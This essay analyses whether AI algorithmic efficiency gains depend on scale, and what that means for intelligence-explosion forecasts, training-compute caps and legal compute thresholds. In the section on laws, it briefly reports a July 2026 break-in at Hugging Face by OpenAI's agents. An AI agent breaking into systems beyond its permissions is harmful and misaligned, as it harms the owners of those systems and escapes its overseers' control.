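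Benchmark scores also saturate. Suppose a tenfold increase in compute raises a model's score from 50% to 76%. On the same S-shaped curve, a model that starts at 95% would gain only about three points from a tenfold increase. A researcher who compared the two gains in points might conclude that the better model had a much flatter slope.

Comparing the compute needed to reach the same score avoids this mistake, because models with equal scores are at the same place on the S-curve. But near the top of the curve, a small error in the score causes a large error in the estimated compute. On this curve, a one-point error changes the estimate by about 8% at a score of 50% and by a factor of about 1.5 at 95%. The benchmark therefore has to be hard enough that the best model in the experiment scores well below the top.

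### How small a difference can the runs detect?

The older-style and modern Transformers show how precise the measurements must be. Over eight tenfold increases in compute, the gap between their exponents would roughly double the modern design's advantage, but each tenfold increase lowers the modern design's reducible loss by only 0.9% more than the older design's. At 10^17 FLOP, where the modern design's reducible loss is about 2.26, that is a difference of 0.02.

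Suppose researchers run each design at five evenly spaced budgets, and each reducible loss has a random error of 0.5%. The range of budgets then determines whether they can detect the difference of 0.004 between the exponents:

| Largest budget divided by smallest | Standard error of the difference in exponents | True difference in standard errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.0039 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 0.0019 | 2.1 |
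| 10,000 | 0.0010 | 4.1 |

With a tenfold range, the difference is no larger than the noise. Matching the last row's precision over that range would take 16 times as many runs. The 0.026 gap between the LSTM and the modern Transformer is large enough to detect even over a tenfold range, so it isn't surprising that Gundlach's group found it in small models.

Gundlach and colleagues report a statistical error of at most 0.001 in each exponent, which would make even the difference of 0.004 look real. But they fitted points along the training curves of a few models, and neighbouring points from the same run have correlated errors, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

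*Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) recovered 115 data points from a published chart and repeated Hoffmann's fit for the exponent that determines how fast model size should grow with compute. The confidence interval was about 0.045 wide, more than 40 times the reported width. The central estimate stayed at about 0.50, which still supports scaling model size and data equally. This exponent is different from α but comes from the same kind of fit.

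### Why equally good fits can disagree

Lowering the floor and the exponent slightly can leave the curve almost unchanged, which adds to the difficulty caused by random error. The modern Transformer's fit, for example, has a floor of 1.9 and an exponent of 0.093. If we assume a floor of 1.8 instead, the best exponent between 10^16 and 10^17 FLOP is about 0.089. The two curves differ by at most 0.001 in loss over that range, so no realistic experiment there could distinguish them. But the second curve predicts the same loss at 4 × 10^23 FLOP as the first does at 10^24.

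An error of 0.1 in the floor is plausible, since published estimates for similar web text run from 1.68 to 2.01. If the researchers use the same wrong floor for both Transformers, the two exponents fall by nearly the same amount, so the difference between them barely changes. But if they fit each floor separately and one comes out 0.1 too low, the error can erase the difference or double it. Methods trained on the same text should therefore share one floor unless clear evidence shows that one of them levels off early.

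*Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) measured how much such fits can differ. On artificial data, two curves both had fitting errors within 1% of the lowest possible. At 300 times the largest training budget, their estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 74.6.

Mlodozeniec and Frei repeated the exercise on four published sets of training runs, looking for curves that fitted at least as well as the one the standard procedure returns. The predictions from these curves differed by factors of 14 to 146. Part of the spread arose because the standard procedure had missed the best fit, leaving an error 2% to 180% above the lowest possible. They offer a search method that avoids this and gives the full range of predictions from all the good fits. The remaining disagreement comes from the data, so better software can't remove it.

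Estimates of past progress are also sensitive to the exponents. The test described earlier held the loss at 10^16 FLOP at its measured value and changed the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25% (0.0065). This moved the estimated total gain from 3,360 times to as little as 485 times or as much as 35,860 times.

When Gundlach and colleagues instead kept the coefficient A fixed, the total ranged from 17 times to 2.16 million times. With A fixed, changing the slope pivots the line around a budget of one FLOP, 16 powers of ten below the experiments. This changes the predicted reducible loss at 10^16 FLOP by roughly a quarter, even though the experiments had measured that loss. The narrower range is therefore the better guide to the uncertainty.

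Training one larger LSTM could narrow that range. With the loss at 10^16 FLOP held fixed, changing the exponent by 0.0065 moves the predicted loss at 10^19 FLOP up or down by about 0.1, which a well-tuned run could easily detect. If the run measured the reducible loss to within 0.5%, the total would be uncertain by a factor of about 1.3 instead of 7 to 11, as long as the line stays straight at larger budgets. At the chip speed and price assumed earlier, a 10^19 FLOP run costs under $20. Tuning and the LSTM's inefficient use of chips would raise the cost many times over, but the experiment would still be cheap.

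### Two calculations that companies could publish

Companies can look for scale dependence with far fewer runs, because they already have scaling curves for last year's methods. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Forethought researcher Tom Davidson (2026) describes two ways to calculate a year's efficiency gain. In his hypothetical example, a company trains its best model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026.

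The natural approach is a full-size comparison. The company uses the 2025 scaling curve to work out how much compute the old methods would have needed to match its new model's performance. In Davidson's example they would have needed 10^26 FLOP, so the gain is about 3.3 times, which he rounds to three. He guesses that companies calculate the rumoured tenfold yearly gains this way.

The alternative is a same-compute comparison. The company trains a smaller model with the 2026 methods and the 2025 budget of 10^25 FLOP. It then asks how much compute the old methods would need to match it.

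| Comparison | Compute with 2026 methods | Compute with 2025 methods for the same performance | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full-size | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 3.3 times |
| Same-compute | 10^25 FLOP | 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP | 2.5 times |

If the new methods only shifted the curve, multiplying compute by the same factor would give the same improvement with the old and new methods. Here, tripling compute with the 2026 methods gives the same improvement as quadrupling it with the 2025 methods. If both curves are power laws with the same floor, the new exponent is log 4/log 3, or 1.26, times the old one. An old exponent of 0.093 would have risen to about 0.117.

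Davidson wants to estimate how fast AI could improve if better software were the only source of progress. With hardware fixed, a company would get only the same-compute gain. He thinks using the full-size figure probably causes little error in practice, because companies are likely to measure progress every few months, and compute grows little in that time.

But a short interval also makes a change of slope harder to detect. If compute triples each year, it grows only about 1.3-fold in three months, and with the exponents implied by Davidson's numbers, the two gains would differ by 7%. A company that wants to measure the slope should use the new methods to train a model with much less compute. At 3 × 10^23 FLOP, a hundredth of the new model's compute, the gain in this example would fall from 3.3 to about 1.0.

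The smaller run also lets the company compare against real runs with the old methods instead of extrapolating. In the full-size comparison, it has to extend the 2025 curve to 10^26 FLOP, ten times beyond its largest run with those methods. If the true gain is threefold at every budget but the company has estimated the old exponent 5% too low, the full-size comparison would give a gain of 3.4 times and the same-compute comparison 3.2 times, so a pure shift would look slightly scale-dependent.

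Davidson asks AI companies to publish the data that these calculations need, which would include the old scaling curve, the compute and performance of the new model, and the performance of the smaller model trained with the same new methods. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast episode with Davidson and his colleague James Tillman, also argues for publication, since the companies hold the data that would settle these questions. A company could reveal a good deal by publishing only the two gains and the budgets behind them, without describing its methods.

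### Looking for a change in k

The same question arises for k, the slope of capability against the logarithm of compute. Ho and colleagues describe how a change in k would appear in benchmark data. If only b, the quality of the algorithms and data, improves, each year's gain in capability at fixed training compute is the same at every budget. If k also increases, the gain is larger at larger budgets.

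For example, if k rose from 0.168 to 0.185 in a year, capability would rise by about 0.12 units more at 10^26 FLOP than at 10^23. To detect this, researchers would need leading models at very different budgets over several years. Ho and colleagues say they had too little data to attempt the test, but they did estimate the yearly rise within 19 narrow bands of compute. Grouping those bands by size shows how noisy the estimates are:

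| Training compute (FLOP) | Number of bands | Yearly rise in capability | Median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^23 to 10^24 | 7 | 0.1 to 1.6 units | 0.3 |
| 10^24 to 10^25 | 7 | 0.3 to 0.8 units | 0.5 |
| 10^25 to 10^26 | 3 | 0.2 to 0.4 units | 0.3 |
| Above 10^26 | 2 | 1.2 units | 1.2 |

The high figure in the last row is weak evidence that k is rising, because each of its two bands contains only three models. The medians in the other rows show no steady trend, and the variation within the first group is more than ten times the effect we are looking for.

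A better approach is to estimate k separately for each generation of models from one company. Models built with the same recipe at several sizes show the effect of compute directly and avoid the selection bias that arises when laboratories with different methods choose their own budgets. The three Llama generations gave values of 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12. Taken literally, these would mean that k has fallen, but each value was estimated from only four models.

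If each capability score has a random error of 0.1 units, estimating k from four evenly spaced models over a tenfold range of compute gives a standard error of about 0.058, a third of k's value. A thousandfold range reduces the standard error to 0.019. Comparing two generations over that wider range could reveal a doubling of k, but detecting a 10% increase would require more models or more precise scores.

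Researchers should leave out distilled models, because distilling only the small models in a family makes k look too low, as in the earlier example. If newer generations contain more distilled models than older ones, k will seem to fall over time even if extra compute is as useful as before.

Ho and colleagues' average k fell only from 0.168 to 0.1625 when they included the models they knew to be distilled, which added Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family. But they think even OpenAI's o3 may have learned partly from GPT-4.5. A reliable test would need companies to disclose which models learned from others and to report scores at the same reasoning effort for every model size.

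### What each result would show

The results of these tests would have different meanings:

| Result | What it would show |
| --- | --- |
| The newer method saves the same factor of compute at every budget | The curve has shifted, and the new method works like cheaper chips |
| The saving grows with compute, and a larger check run confirms it | The newer method has a steeper slope |
| The saving shrinks as compute grows | The newer method has a flatter slope, so efficiency partly replaces compute |
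| The saving grows at first, but becomes constant after researchers retune the older method or rebalance its model size and data | The older method was far from its best at large budgets, and the slope of the frontier hasn't changed |
| The saving rises without limit near a loss that the older method can't get below | The older method has a higher floor, and below it the gain is undefined |
| The full-size comparison gives a clearly larger gain than the same-compute comparison | The gain grows with compute, at least between those two budgets |
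| The two comparisons agree | The curve has shifted, or the budgets are too close together to show a change of slope |
| k is higher in newer model families, without distilled models | Extra compute adds more capability than before, though α may be unchanged |
| The margin of error includes both a constant and a growing saving | The experiment needs a wider range of compute or more precise runs |

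## What does the answer change for forecasts and compute limits?

Whether efficiency shifts the scaling curve or makes it steeper matters most when training runs stop growing, because gains that depend on scale then stop growing too. It therefore affects both forecasts in which AI research speeds itself up without new hardware and proposals to restrain AI by capping training compute.

### A feedback loop with fixed hardware

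Forecasters call this self-acceleration a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and find more efficient methods. The same chips can then run more or better AI researchers, which find the next methods sooner. Diminishing returns work against this because the easiest ideas run out. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of removing duplicated web text, which developers can do only once.

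The parameter r measures which effect is stronger. If doubling all the research done so far multiplies efficiency by 2^r, then r is the return to research. Davidson gives the common way to estimate it:

r = (growth rate of efficiency) / (growth rate of research input)

Suppose AI systems do all the research, at a speed proportional to their efficiency, and let r be the number of times their efficiency doubles when total research doubles. Progress then accelerates if r stays above 1 and slows down if it stays below. If r is 2, doubling total research makes the systems four times as efficient. The next doubling requires twice as much research, but they work four times as fast, so it takes half as long. If r is 0.5, efficiency rises only 1.41-fold and the next doubling takes 1.41 times as long. Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1.

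### How larger training runs inflate r

Those estimates come from years in which training compute grew rapidly. If every efficiency gain is a pure shift, this doesn't matter. But if gains grow with compute, some of the measured efficiency came from larger training runs, and a company with fixed hardware couldn't repeat that part.

Davidson illustrates this with made-up numbers for mixtures of experts. A company discovers the method, scales up its training runs 1,000-fold, and measures a fourfold gain. If compute had stayed fixed, the gain would have been 1.1-fold. Growth rates are differences in logarithms, so using the larger figure makes the method's contribution to r about 15 times too large.

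We can make a similar calculation with the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues of progress from 2012 to 2023. Suppose, purely for illustration, that research input grew 1,000-fold over that period. Then r is the logarithm of the total efficiency gain divided by the logarithm of 1,000:

| Compute at which the gains are counted | Total gain | r |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A typical 2023 budget, 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 3,360 times | 1.18 |
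| For the Transformer, a 2017 budget | about 740 times | 0.96 |
| 10^16 FLOP throughout | about 20 times | 0.43 |

The middle row replaces the Transformer's 352-fold gain at 2023 budgets with its roughly 77-fold gain when it was new, and changes nothing else. It is the best guide to an explosion, in which a company would apply each new method at the budget it already had. The last row exaggerates the correction, because that company's fixed budget would be enormous by comparison. All three rows depend on the long extrapolations described earlier.

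James Tillman, in an article for Forethought, compares growing and fixed compute using the larger totals from the first version of the Gundlach paper. Efficiency rose 21,400-fold with growing compute, but would have risen only 155-fold with compute fixed at 10^18 FLOP. With compute fixed, efficiency doubles about every 13 months instead of about every 7, which roughly halves r. Even this slower growth comes almost entirely from the switch to Transformers. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) also considers the case where progress is half as fast at fixed training compute, and concludes that this could very plausibly block an intelligence explosion.

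### Would it stop an explosion?

Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, thinks scale dependence makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule it out. His two corrections to earlier estimates of r work in opposite directions. Many of those estimates assumed that efficiency grows threefold a year, and he now favours tenfold. By the formula above, using tenfold multiplies r by log 10/log 3, or about 2.1. Halving r to account for scale dependence would almost cancel that increase.

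Ho leans against predicting an explosion because he expects methods that bring huge gains at fixed compute to be hard to find. If they were easy to find, he suggests, researchers would probably have found them already. But he accepts that much more capable AI researchers might find them, or that better data and training environments might provide the gains instead. He still gives a roughly 15% chance that efficiency will rise 100,000-fold in a year.

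Davidson agrees about the direction of the correction but thinks it is small, because companies probably measure their gains every few months. This is a good answer if r comes from companies' internal figures, but it doesn't help with estimates based on *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which fitted a single trend to 11 years of published models. His guess about how companies measure progress is also hard to check from outside the companies.

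Tillman thinks scale dependence could support either side. If larger budgets make new kinds of methods worthwhile, an explosion that begins after further scaling might uncover many that are useless today. He compares training runs of 10^27 and 10^32 FLOP. Such methods would also be easier to notice at the larger budget, because a big advantage shows up even in a clumsy experiment. A method that saves a factor of three today might save a factor of 100 if researchers found it later, with more compute.

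He supports this partly by analogy. The human brain is largely a scaled-up primate brain, yet people can do many calculations that other primates can't. Good organisation probably also helps a group of 10,000 people more than a group of ten. These analogies are weak evidence about training methods. His stronger argument is that scale dependence makes past progress a less reliable guide, so it should widen the range of plausible values for r as well as lower the central estimate.

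Compute for experiments is a separate constraint, which would matter even if every efficiency gain shifted the scaling curve without changing its slope. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) shows that the answer to its title question depends on whether more research labour can make up for a shortage of compute. If it can't, adding AI researchers soon stops helping. An explosion would then require ideas to become easier to find so quickly that even a fixed team of people would make progress at an increasing rate. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, ideas have become harder to find.

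Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* argues that this constraint is serious because the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Its writer was on the team behind the multi-query and sparse attention experiments.

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the feedback directly. In their model, progress becomes self-sustaining if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. From reported gains in engineers' productivity, they roughly estimate that each point has added 9% since coding agents appeared. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, productivity would grow about 3.3-fold a year at 9% per point, compared with about 7.1-fold at 15%. They conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough to make progress self-sustaining, though it has been strengthening.

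### How long would a cap on training last?

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The cap is slightly below the training compute of some existing models, such as DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

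They also want to restrict research on better algorithms, which they call "normally a bad idea" but think necessary here. One of their reasons is that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. If that rate continues at a fixed budget, the cap loses force quickly. The table shows how much compute the methods available on the first day would need to match a later run at the cap:

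| Years after the cap begins | If efficiency still grows 3-fold a year | If half of that growth depended on larger runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10^24 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
| 1 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 5.2 × 10^24 |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10^26 | 1.6 × 10^25 |

In the middle column, a run at the cap after 4.2 years matches a 10^26 FLOP run at the start. To hold capability constant, regulators would have to cut the cap to a third of its level every year. After 4.2 years it would be 10^22 FLOP, the level below which the proposal requires no monitoring. In the right-hand column, efficiency grows 1.73-fold a year (the square root of three), so the cap takes 8.4 years to weaken by the same amount. If all the efficiency growth depended on larger runs, the cap would remain as restrictive as it was at the start.

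Small clusters show the same problem. The proposal allows up to 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. At the 3 × 10^14 operations a second assumed earlier for each chip, 16 chips would take 6.6 years to train a model that requires 10^24 operations. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, then after three years the same chips could train an equally capable model in about three months.

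A steeper curve also makes a compute cap more restrictive from the start. If a cap limits a developer to a hundredth of the compute it would otherwise use, the exponents from Gundlach and colleagues imply that reducible loss is 53% higher for a modern Transformer and 36% higher for an LSTM.

Tillman concludes that scale dependence strengthens the case for a compute cap and weakens the case for also banning research. It also weakens the case for plans that keep increasing compute while trying to slow algorithmic progress. One such plan, AI 2040, would raise the largest runs from 10^26 to 10^32 FLOP by 2035. At those budgets, methods with a better slope would be easy to notice. Tillman argues that if nobody had invented the Transformer by 2026, even a terrible implementation of it might beat an LSTM by a factor of 100.

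A cap limits the value of such methods much more effectively than it prevents their discovery. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates the compute used in each one's original experiments. The Transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, a 25,000th of the proposed cap. Researchers could have developed about half of the 36 without exceeding GPT-2's training compute. Nine needed negligible compute because they perform the same calculations more efficiently.

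However, the compute behind the other innovations grew about 2.5-fold a year, so a cap may obstruct future research more than these figures suggest. Barnett also left out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale. But researchers under a cap would have good reason to look for methods that work well with little compute, so past dependence on scale may exaggerate how much a cap would slow them.

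*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives estimates of yearly efficiency gains ranging from 3- to 60-fold. At 60-fold, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of 100 in just over a year, weakening a compute cap by the same factor. But the 60-fold figure measures how fast followers catch up with stronger models. Under a worldwide cap, they would have only existing stronger models to learn from, so the rate would probably fall.

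Some of Scher and colleagues' reasons for restricting research don't depend on the average rate of progress. One discovery can bring several years' progress at once, with little warning, and a new approach to AI might need far less compute than deep learning. Evidence that most past gains depended on scale doesn't rule out either possibility.

### Thresholds in law

Existing laws use compute thresholds to trigger duties, such as publishing safety policies or assessing risks, rather than to cap training. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk.

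McCandlish wants to lower the American figure to match the European one. IT之家 reports that Anthropic called 10^26 FLOP a starting point when it supported SB 53, and that it has recommended 10^25 for large developers since June 2026. McCandlish argues that a 10^26 threshold alone can miss highly capable models, since most Claude models released in 2026 used less compute. He also says that relying on it left the Hugging Face incident, a July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents, outside regulation. He expects capabilities to improve faster as AI systems do more of the research, even if training runs barely grow, so he wants rules to consider what models can do and how much AI speeds up research.

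If efficiency grows threefold a year, lowering a threshold tenfold offsets 2.1 years of progress. At Ho's tenfold rate, it offsets one year. Scale dependence doesn't protect these thresholds as it would protect a cap, because developers can keep increasing compute, discover methods on their largest runs, and apply those that also work on smaller ones. They can also distil a large model into one that stays below the threshold.

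Whether a model crosses a legal threshold also depends on which compute the law counts. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommended counting only pretraining, because reporting and evaluating every fine-tuned version again would be extremely burdensome for developers. California's SB 53 also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP of pretraining and 4 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning would cross its threshold, but not if only pretraining counted. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that neither method counts inference compute.

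McCandlish's disclosure also worried supporters of international limits. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong discussion, backslashN (2026) feared that unmonitored clusters might soon be large enough to train dangerous models. Vladimir Nesov replied that the disclosure covered most of the year's Claude models, and that the strongest may have used more compute. If one of them took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and methods have since become three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed cap.

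A limit on pretraining loss would avoid this erosion, since developers with a more efficient method would reach the limit sooner but couldn't go past it. Kaplan describes a proposal by Pachocki in which companies would each commit to stay above a given loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Larsen and colleagues think a simple version would help, though less than other ways of slowing development.
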